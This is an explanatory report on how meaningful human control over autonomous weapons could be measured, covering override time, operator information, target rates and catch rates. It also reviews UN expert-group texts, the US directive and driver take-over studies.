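# Measuring meaningful human control over targeting: override time, operator information and target rate

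## What is human supervision of a weapon, and what would it mean to measure it?

Human supervision of a weapon means watching a machine that finds, selects and attacks targets, approving or refusing what it proposes, and stopping it when it is about to hit the wrong thing. One such machine, the Israeli Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It is a drone that looks for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. The demand that people keep *meaningful human control* over every attack is more recent. Campaigners put it to the British government in 2013, and many states have since taken up the phrase. These states agree that human involvement should be substantial but still disagree about what that requires.

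An observer should be able to tell whether a particular crew has such control. A supervisor needs time to react, some information about the target, and few enough targets to examine each one properly. If the supervision works, it should also stop some of the machine's mistakes. An observer can in principle measure all four.

### One attack under three arrangements

Attacks pass through roughly the same stages, which soldiers call the kill chain. A sensor detects an object. A person or a program identifies it, tracks it and selects it as a target. The weapon leaves its launcher, travels and hits. In an example with invented times, an air-defence battery's radar picks up a fast object at second 0. At second 4, the software labels the object a hostile missile and sounds an alert at the operator's console. The battery can launch at second 24, and its interceptor then needs 15 seconds to reach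 the object.

With a **human in the loop**, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. When second 24 passes, nothing launches until the operator presses a button. The American company Anduril's Altius drones find a possible target, and the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Decision support systems, which propose targets or attacks for a person to approve, also belong in this category, at least formally.

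With a **human on the loop**, the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. The battery launches at second 24 if the operator does nothing, so hesitation now allows the attack instead of preventing it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile is the best-known example. It shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003, which Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames on the requirement that operators veto attacks quickly.

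With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can observe and stop an attack in time once the weapon is active. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, describes how two sensor-fuzed munitions, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS, work this way. A commander picks an area shortly before launch. Sensors then search that area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first object that matches, with no further input from the commander. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match.

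These three labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius, a drone that can fly a whole mission alone, with an operator "on the loop", but its users reportedly keep a person in the loop by design and by procedure. A supervisor can also drop out of the loop without anyone choosing it, if jamming cuts the radio link to a drone that goes on attacking or if an alert comes too late. The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop therefore depends partly on how many seconds the operator has to intervene, so nobody can classify a weapon as one or the other without measuring that time.

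### How "meaningful" entered the debate

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, compared that promise with the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the system could properly assess the legal principles. Article 36 concluded that a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

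The group asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Article 36's memorandum on sensor-fuzed munitions, written for diplomats in Geneva that November, added the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That person is in the loop but does not control the attack.

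Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 turned the idea into a fuller framework three years later. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, name four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
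- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They write that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process may intervene as long as a person still can. This requirement is too loose to test as written. They also tie control to the single attack, which they treat as the unit to which the law applies human judgment, but they concede that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time the targets within one attack may be. If a swarm of drones strikes twelve vehicles, an observer may count one decision or twelve, and any rate or percentage depends on that choice.

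Roff and Moyes regard the word "meaningful" as a placeholder for work still to be done, and they expect a political decision on how much control is enough. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase "meaningful human control" has not yet led to a clear and enforceable standard. He notes that the United States rejects the focus on "control" altogether, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every context.

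Philosophers have also asked what makes control over any system, such as a weapon or a car, meaningful. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which Calvert (2025) summarises in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to follow human reasons and intentions. *Tracing* requires at least one person who can exert control over the system and bears moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition explicitly requires a veto. A sensor-fuzed shell might satisfy tracking on a plain occupied only by tanks and fail it beside a road with school buses, although nobody could stop the shell in either place. Control in this sense includes more than supervision, and override time measures only part of it.

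### Supervisory control and its levels

Engineers studied the supervisor's job long before the weapons debate began. They call it *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for automated equipment, watches it and intervenes when needed. A lift operator who overrides the automatic door to hold it open for a late passenger does a very simple version of this job. In a power station or a command post, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the result.

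Two ideas from this research recur throughout the weapons literature. *Situation awareness* is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The research also produced a famous ten-level scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remote-controlled underwater vehicles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so because people then tended to think that a system was either automated or not. Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts opposed to autonomous weapons, later adapted such levels to targeting and reduced them to five. The table condenses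 the ten levels from the versions in SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and matches them approximately to Sharkey's five.

| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of work | Sharkey's level for weapons | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | 1: a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | In |
| 2–3 | The computer offers several options, or ranks them | 2: the program lists targets and a person chooses | In |
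| 4–5 | The computer recommends one option; at level 5 it acts once the person approves | 3: the program selects a target and a person must approve | In |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | 4: the program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On |
| 7–10 | The computer acts and informs the person always, on request, when its program calls for it, or never | 5: the program selects and attacks without a person | Out |

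The fit is worst at level 7, where the computer acts first and reports afterwards. When an underwater arm turns a bolt, that report comes too late for the operator to intervene. A missile takes time to arrive, so if its crew can still destroy it in flight, they can act on a prompt report of the launch.

Sharkey calls level 1 of his scale the ideal. He thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the operator really deliberates, but he distrusts ranked lists because people may simply take the top entry. He rejects the other three levels. Against level 3, he cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when that choice was wrong. He considers level 4 worse because a short veto period leaves the operator no time for doubt and the attack goes ahead by default.

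The experiment supports the worry about automation bias, but it may not be enough to support a blanket verdict on level 3. That level covers both an operator with ten minutes, live video and one proposal an hour, and an operator with ten seconds, a symbol on a map and a queue of proposals. Level 6 of the older scale has the same defect, since it covers both a two-second and a two-hour window for a veto. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reports that critics faulted the scale for giving designers no guidance, and that its inventors never meant it to.

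Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep Sharkey's five levels with slight changes and propose "if-then" rules, under which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine the level that the law requires. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to using a single scale, on which every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control, and argues that designers can achieve high levels of both. It also describes an earlier refinement that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. These stages show what is distinctive about decision support systems, in which a person still makes the decision but software has already done much of the acquiring and analysing on which it rests.

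Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful control, which an observer could come closer to checking. The operator should be fully aware of the target area when the attack starts, be able to perceive and react to changes, take an active mental part, have sufficient time to deliberate, and have a way to abort the attack quickly. Sharkey doesn't specify how much time is sufficient.

### Four candidate measures

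The **override margin** puts a figure on time. The *veto window* runs from the operator's first cue about an attack to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. The *override time* is what the person and the equipment need to stop it, from the same cue until the command takes effect. Then

override margin = veto window − override time.

In the air-defence example, the alert comes at second 4 and the launch at second 24. If nobody can recall the interceptor after launch, the veto window is 20 seconds. If the operator needs 11 seconds to grasp the alert and decide, and the equipment needs 3 to respond, the override time is 14 seconds and the margin is 6. If the radar instead detects the object late and the alert sounds at second 14, the window shrinks to 10 seconds and the margin to minus 4. The operator then cannot veto the launch in time, so the human is out of the loop for this attack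 even though the console still has a veto button.

**Supervision depth** is how much of each attack the operator can see, check and change before it happens. The literature has no standard unit for it. In Article 36's example, a person who presses a fire button when a light comes on has almost no supervision depth, however long the light stays on.

The **target presentation rate** is the number of targets shown to an operator per hour. It limits the average time the operator can spend on each one. An operator who reviews 60 targets an hour has at most a minute for each on average, and at 180 an hour the average falls to 20 seconds. Rest breaks lower these averages, and extra time spent on a difficult case leaves less for the others.

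The **catch rate** is the share of the system's wrong attacks or recommendations that the operator stops. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the operator stops 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60 per cent and 20 wrong attacks go ahead. If a better system made only 10 errors and the operator's catch rate stayed the same, 4 would go ahead. The catch rate therefore measures the supervision, but it is a poor guide to the danger to civilians without the system's own error rate. It also needs to be reported with a figure for the correct attacks that the operator stops, because an operator who stops every attack has a catch rate of 100 per cent.

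Margin, depth and presentation rate measure the conditions in which a person supervises, while the catch rate measures the results. A condition is a valid measure of supervision only if it predicts whether wrong attacks get stopped. The direct way to test this is to hold the machine's errors fixed, change one condition and count how many errors operators catch. If operators with 60 seconds catch no more errors than operators with 20, the extra 40 seconds add nothing to control in that task, even if a regulation requires them.

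Some of the prediction follows from the definitions alone. If the margin is negative, the operator cannot veto an error in time. A positive margin makes a veto possible but doesn't ensure one, since the operator may have plenty of time but no means of telling a bus from a tank, or may have both and trust the machine anyway. Experiments and accident records are needed to learn how these conditions combine. They will not cover accountability, the third of Article 36's requirements, because it depends on courts and chains of command.

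The catch rate is hard to measure directly because somebody has to know which attacks were wrong, and in war that knowledge often comes late or never. Errors may also be too rare. An operator who reviews 200 recommendations from a system that errs once in a hundred will meet about two errors, which are too few for an inspector to estimate the catch rate usefully. Exercises can get round this by planting errors, but they lose some realism. Time, information and workload are easier to observe because an inspector can get much of the evidence from a console's design and logs before the weapon has attacked anyone.

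## Do current rules say how much time or information a supervisor must have?

Neither the latest United Nations text on autonomous weapons nor the main American directive sets a standard for how much time an operator must have. Both require human judgment and address what operators must understand, but only in general terms.

### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its member states, now 128, told the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to write "elements of an instrument", a set of points that could become a treaty or something weaker. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025),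 shows where the group stood before its last year of work.

Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law, above all international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). That law obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The draft then lists measures states should take to secure this judgement and control.

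Only one measure in the draft concerns how quickly someone can intervene. Under it, states should ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", and/or that the weapon can destroy or neutralise itself. The draft does not define "timely", so nobody can say which override times would meet the standard. The "and/or" weakens the measure further, because a shell that can self-destruct could satisfy it even if nobody can stop the shell after firing.

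Current rules cover information in more detail than time, but most of what they cover concerns the weapon, not the target. States should provide understandable interfaces and train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. An operator could have all of this and still not know why the software has marked a particular lorry as a target. The NGO Article 36 included that knowledge in its minimum requirements in 2013.

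The draft does not limit how many targets one person may supervise. Under its closest provision, states can restrict the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own, along with the types of target, the duration and the area. A cap of ten engagements would limit the harm from one activation, but all ten could still occur within a minute.

The draft doesn't set a catch rate either. Under the draft, states should test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, and should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It sets no acceptable level of bias to compare with the results of an exercise.

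Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers raised some of these weaknesses in January. A few objected that testing, training and legal reviews were only recommendations. Others regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The chair restored that language in his July 2026 draft, but the group removed it two months later.

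### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on Friday, 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that day, and the meeting ended early on Saturday. The text is non-binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

By then the key phrase had changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegations argued over the new word order for much of the last week. Their arguments appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts made by speech recognition. Israel welcomed the change because it feared that the old phrase, read as a single concept, would suggest that a person keeps controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that if "human" applies only to "judgment", a reader might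 conclude that a machine could control itself.

The chair summarised the result a few days later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and sets out how people exercise them. According to Italy, people may do so directly or indirectly. It must also be possible to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

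That last requirement is weaker than the one in the December draft, under which states should ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. An examiner could check that understanding by questioning them. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair changed the wording that day because understanding is difficult to ensure. A state could arguably meet the new wording by providing a good manual, even if the crew has not read it.

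Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed, and attributes the removals to Russia and the United States, among others. The last four terms matter most for measurement. A delegation from Nottingham University had proposed definitions for them a day before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript. It defined reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly, which is also needed to interpret a catch rate. It defined traceability as recording and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which could help an inspector work out what an operator saw and when.

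The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had urged the group to keep these terms. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful human control. The ICRC also conceded in the September debate that the control measures set no thresholds, not even a maximum area or duration. The late changes that Human Rights Watch lists were all cuts, so they added no thresholds.

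The text applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The United Nations transcript of 4 September records the chair's statement that this depends on the weapon's capability, not the purpose of its design. A drone that can attack alone is therefore covered even if its crew approves every strike. Decision support software seems to fall outside the text because it doesn't attack anything itself. The text therefore has no rule on the target presentation rate for this software, whose operators spend their time approving its proposals.

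### What states think the text requires

The sharpest disagreement of the final week was over Ireland's proposed wording, which would require that someone be able to act on a judgment while the weapon is operating. Singapore replied with the example of an air-defence system whose targets arrive within seconds. It argued that a person is unlikely to intervene meaningfully in that time, and that requiring constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy.

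Norway answered that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, a person must be able to apply the outcome of that judgment to the weapon then. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control. Norway also pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which attackers must reassess an attack as circumstances change. A decision made before activation may therefore be enough in some attacks but not in all.

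Pakistan then distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a commander who planned diligently would meet the obligation whatever the weapon could do afterwards. An investigator can judge care from orders, training records and planning documents, but judging capacity requires measuring either the override margin or how well the limits set in advance restrict the weapon.

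The ICRC reads humanitarian law as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which they can do in part by choosing the target type, place and duration beforehand. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, and its reading does not include a general right of veto. Türkiye went further on 4 September, stating for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use.

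States also disagree about whether the listed measures are compulsory. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the list in the July draft, which included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The ICRC and Egypt treated the measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, so a weapon without this ability would fall short. Israel called them practical tools for specific circumstances, which would let a weapon's owner decide that the ability was not appropriate in a particular case. Israel said that South Korea and the United States read the measures the same way.

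In 2025 the chair asked states which contextual factors should determine the necessary "amount and timing" of judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The drafts a year later named factors, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities, but included no method for deriving an amount or a time from them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

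The report went to the convention's five-yearly Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Support for binding rules was broad. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations argued for a mandate to finish a protocol within one year.

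The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The experts instead received a mandate for 2027 and 2028. A News reported that they are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form in 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement that keeps a treaty possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

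The new mandate covers how states apply and implement humanitarian law, so it allows more detail on time and information. In September the United States had asked for subgroups on technical questions and for voluntary exchanges about how armed forces comply with the law, and India had wanted a forum for comparing national practice. If armed forces used such exchanges to report how long their crews have to stop an attack, the experts would get figures that the text lacks. But the armed forces with the weakest supervision would have the least reason to volunteer those figures.

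### What the American rules require of a weapon and its operator

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the American armed forces. The 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

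A crew may see from the system's status that the radar works, the missiles are ready and the system is in automatic mode, but not know why the software classified an aircraft as a missile. The directive links the interface to informed decisions about targets, but it does not specify which facts about a target the operator needs.

The directive comes closest to a time standard in its definition of an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon, its term for a weapon with a human on the loop. Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur. An engineer could derive a veto window for each weapon from this requirement. For a missile battery that might mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile missile, the first hit is unacceptable, so the window closes at launch, or later if the crew can destroy its own missile in flight. For a gun that protects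 an empty stretch of sea against drones, a few wasted bursts may be tolerable, so the window is longer. Officials would first have to specify what damage is unacceptable, and the directive includes no scale for this.

Two further provisions limit the weapon rather than help the supervisor. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. Developers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions. Neither provision requires a specific catch rate.

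In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, so these provisions reflect only the 2023 text. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would require supervision, termination and monitoring data. The monitoring data could be the most useful of the three for measurement, because an inspector could calculate override margins from them if they recorded the time of every alert and operator command.

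The table sets the two UN texts beside the 2023 directive.

| Text | Time | Information | Workload | Results | Number for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | "Timely" deactivation and/or self-destruction; limits on duration | Understandable interfaces; training on capabilities and limitations | Limits on a weapon's engagements, none on targets per operator | Testing; less automation bias "as much as possible" | None |
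| UN elements, September 2026 | Direct or indirect control, with no minimum time to intervene | People can understand the use and anticipated effects | No limit on targets per operator | No reliability requirement after the final cuts | None |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Supervisor can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage | Understandable interface; feedback on system status | No limit on targets per operator | Realistic testing, without a required catch rate | None |

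### Should the standard stay open?

Those who want to leave the standard open argue that weapons and settings differ too much for one rule. Canada told the experts that people may have to act before or during an attack, directly or indirectly, depending on the circumstances. The United Kingdom said that human control at one point is only part of a larger set of controls that runs through a weapon's whole life. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

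This is a good argument against setting a single minimum time for all weapons. If a treaty required that operators always have at least 30 seconds to veto an attack, many air-defence systems could not comply, including some that protect civilians from missiles. A drone that circles for an hour before it attacks would comply, even if its operator needed ten minutes to find out whether a building was a school.

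Opponents reply that nobody can check compliance with an open standard. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" turn safeguards into options, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared an "optional menu". When the words "as feasible" appeared in the draft of 3 September, Sri Lanka objected that they would make a legal duty depend on operational preference. In an intense battle, a force could declare supervision unfeasible and let the software run unmonitored. Austria worried that states would interpret the standard in many different ways. If a state chooses its own standard and keeps the only evidence, others can hardly show that it broke the rules.

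Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. Differences between weapons are a reason not to set a universal number, but they don't rule out requiring each state to choose a number for each weapon and setting, write it down and test crews against it. Norway's proposal on engagements takes this approach and would limit how many attacks a weapon may carry out before a person has to authorise it again. The limit could be two for one weapon and twenty for another, and an inspector could count the attacks in either case.

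The same approach works for time. A rule could require a positive override margin wherever a state relies on a supervisor's veto, without specifying a number of seconds. The veto window and the time allowed to the crew would both vary with the weapon and the threat. Singapore's air-defence battery would probably fail this test when missiles arrive within seconds. Singapore could then no longer present the veto as the means of control, and would have to show that the limits set before activation were enough.

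## How long does a person need to stop an attack?

A rule that requires a positive override margin works only if someone can measure the override time. The equipment takes part of that time and the person takes the rest. An engineer can time the equipment on a test range and expect much the same result the next day. People are harder to time because the same operator may need two seconds for an easy case and twenty for a confusing one.

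### The parts of override time

In this example, an operator watches the camera feed from a small munition that dives at its target. When the software picks a target, it sends the operator a cue, and the operator can press a button to abort the dive. The table splits the override time into six parts, using invented figures.

| Part | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Display delay | The cue travels from the munition to the operator's screen | 0.5 |
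| Noticing | The operator turns to the cue | 1 |
| Understanding | The operator works out what the munition is about to hit | 5 |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to abort and presses the button | 2 |
| Sending the command | The radio link carries the command to the munition | 0.5 |
| Weapon's response | The munition steers far enough aside to miss | 1.5 |

The override time is the sum, 10.5 seconds. The equipment accounts for 2.5 seconds and the operator for 8. The override time starts when the software issues the cue, so it includes the half second before the cue reaches the screen.

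The veto window depends on the munition's speed and its distance from the target when the cue comes. Suppose the munition dives at 50 metres per second. If the cue comes at 1,000 metres, impact is 20 seconds away, and the operator has 17.5 seconds after the 2.5-second equipment delay. If the cue comes at 300 metres, impact is 6 seconds away and the operator has 3.5 seconds. The override margin is therefore 9.5 seconds in the early case and minus 4.5 seconds in the late one, so the same crew with the same munition can stop the attack only in the early case.

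If the cue comes at 125 metres or less, the equipment delay alone takes up the whole window, and nobody can stop the munition however fast they react. A better radio link helps most when the cue comes late. Cutting one second of equipment delay raises the operator's time from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds in the late case, a gain of about 29%, and from 17.5 to 18.5 seconds in the early case, a gain of about 6%.

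The result also depends on when timing starts. It should start when the operator learns which target the software has picked, because an operator cannot judge an attack on a particular lorry before knowing that the software has picked it. A manufacturer might prefer to start timing earlier, when the munition begins its search, perhaps minutes before impact.

Some parts of the sequence can overlap. An operator can rest a thumb on the abort button while still studying the picture, or abort first and look more closely afterwards. Testers therefore need to time the whole sequence as well as its parts, because adding up the times for each part may overestimate how long a practised crew takes.

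### Why an average is not enough

Suppose two crews each practise ten aborts. The steady crew needs 5 to 7 seconds every time and averages 6. The erratic crew needs 3 seconds in eight drills and 18 seconds in the other two, and also averages 6. With a veto window of 8 seconds, the steady crew stops all ten attacks and the erratic crew stops eight. With a window of 4 seconds, the steady crew stops none and the erratic crew still stops eight.

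An inspector could not tell these crews apart from their averages alone. The useful figure is the probability that the override time is shorter than the veto window, which is specific to a particular crew, task and window. Drills in which the operator never reacts produce no override time to record, but they have to count as failures. Leaving them out makes the crew look better than it is.

Testers also cannot time a crew under no time pressure and then compare the result with a short combat window, because people act faster when they have less time and may do the job worse. Experiments on drivers show both effects.

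### How fast drivers take back control

Researchers have published far more on drivers than on weapon crews. In a highly automated car, the driver may read or play a game until the car warns of a situation it cannot handle. The driver then has a few seconds to take over. Like a weapon operator, the driver has to go from idle supervision to action before a deadline.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in a motorway simulator. The car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while the drivers did a demanding visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. Then the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in the driver's lane. Half of the drivers got a warning 5 seconds before they would have reached the crash, and the other half got one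 7 seconds before. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the free middle lane.

Among the 28 drivers in the analysis, those given 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. Those given 7 seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65 seconds, so on average they used at least half of the two extra seconds before braking or steering.

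The quicker reactions were generally worse. Three drivers in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot. Faced with the same crash, drivers of the automated car braked and swerved two to three times as hard as drivers who had been steering by hand all along. A test that measured only time would count all of these reactions as successes if the driver acted before the deadline.

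*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown.

A look at pairs of conditions within the same studies shows how much the set-up matters:

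- drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average;
- drivers who had a device in their hands took 1.33 seconds longer;
- drivers who had already taken over once were 1.00 second faster the next time;
- drivers who got a sound or a vibration were 1.41 seconds faster than those who got only a visual signal, although few studies made this comparison.

These differences are large compared with the 3.5 seconds that the operator of the diving munition has in the late case. If testers let a crew rehearse the scenario once, they might record a time that the crew could not match when taken by surprise. A crew that watches a silent screen while filling in a form may be much slower than one that has its hands free and hears an alarm.

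An operator with 3.5 seconds has more than the average reaction time, but that may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. They point out that the slowest drivers determine the risk of a collision, and that the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. They therefore consider their analysis unsuitable for guidelines on how much time is safe.

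Individual drivers differ even more than group averages do. In simulator tests by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to switch to manual control, according to The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Those with a distracting second task took much longer. A sample of 28 drivers, as in the BMW simulator, can give a fair estimate of the average time but only a poor one of how long the slowest one in a hundred would take.

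### Acting before understanding

Take-over time measures when a driver brakes or steers, and a driver can do both without knowing what is in the next lane. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured what people know after a given time. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. Each person watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a map of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster.

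Longer clips led to better maps, but the improvement stopped at different points for different kinds of knowledge.

| What participants had to reproduce | Clip length after which more time brought no clear gain |
|---|---|
| The lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
| The number of cars | 7 seconds |
| The overall shape of the layout | 7 seconds |
| The position of each car | 12 seconds |
| The relative speed of each car | None up to 20 seconds |

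Lu and colleagues explain the result for speed by saying that people have to find the cars before they can follow each one long enough to see how it moves. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on.

Relative speed matters because people need it to predict what will happen next. Apart from relative speed, the experiment mostly tested perception, which is only the first part of situation awareness. Nobody asked the participants which car was dangerous or what they would do about it. The participants were also alert, knew a test was coming and came from an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average. Lu and colleagues therefore think their figures may be too low for real drivers. They also reject a single recommended warning time, because the time people needed depended strongly on the traffic.

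Lu and colleagues review other experiments that also distinguish a quick reaction from a good one. In one simulator study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when driving themselves. In another, few drivers got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, but drivers did considerably better with 5 or 8 seconds.

A study of radiologists is closer to targeting in one respect, because its participants were trained to judge images. They found 70 per cent of the obvious cancers after a quarter of a second with an X-ray, and 98 per cent with unlimited time. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30 and 74 per cent. If targeting works similarly, a short window would still let operators catch obvious errors, such as a munition diving at a bright yellow school bus, but they would miss many errors that take some study to see.

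In the motorway experiment, participants' own ratings of time and difficulty showed no significant correlation with their accuracy. An inspector who relies on a questionnaire asking operators whether they had enough time could therefore approve a window that is too short.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the US Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by its policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, describes the rule as five seconds between the machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

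The rule would cover lethal decisions about people and about platforms such as vehicles and ships. It would exclude defensive systems that have no time to wait. The essay's examples are systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which defend vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds. In other cases, an operational commander could waive the minimum if the mission required it and Congress received notice. ARI compares this notice with how Congress already learns of cyber operations and covert action.

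ARI presents five seconds as a minimum, which commanders could raise where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. The group concedes that time alone is not enough, since operators also need training and an interface that shows the basis for a recommendation. It argues that neither can help if operators have too little time to think.

The proposal doesn't specify when the five seconds start and end. If they run from the recommendation to the engagement, they include equipment delays. A launcher with 2.5 seconds of delay would leave its operator only 2.5 seconds, less than the roughly three seconds that ARI gives as the lower limit for even minimal awareness. A statute could avoid this by measuring the five seconds from when the recommendation appears on the screen to the last moment when pressing the button still works.

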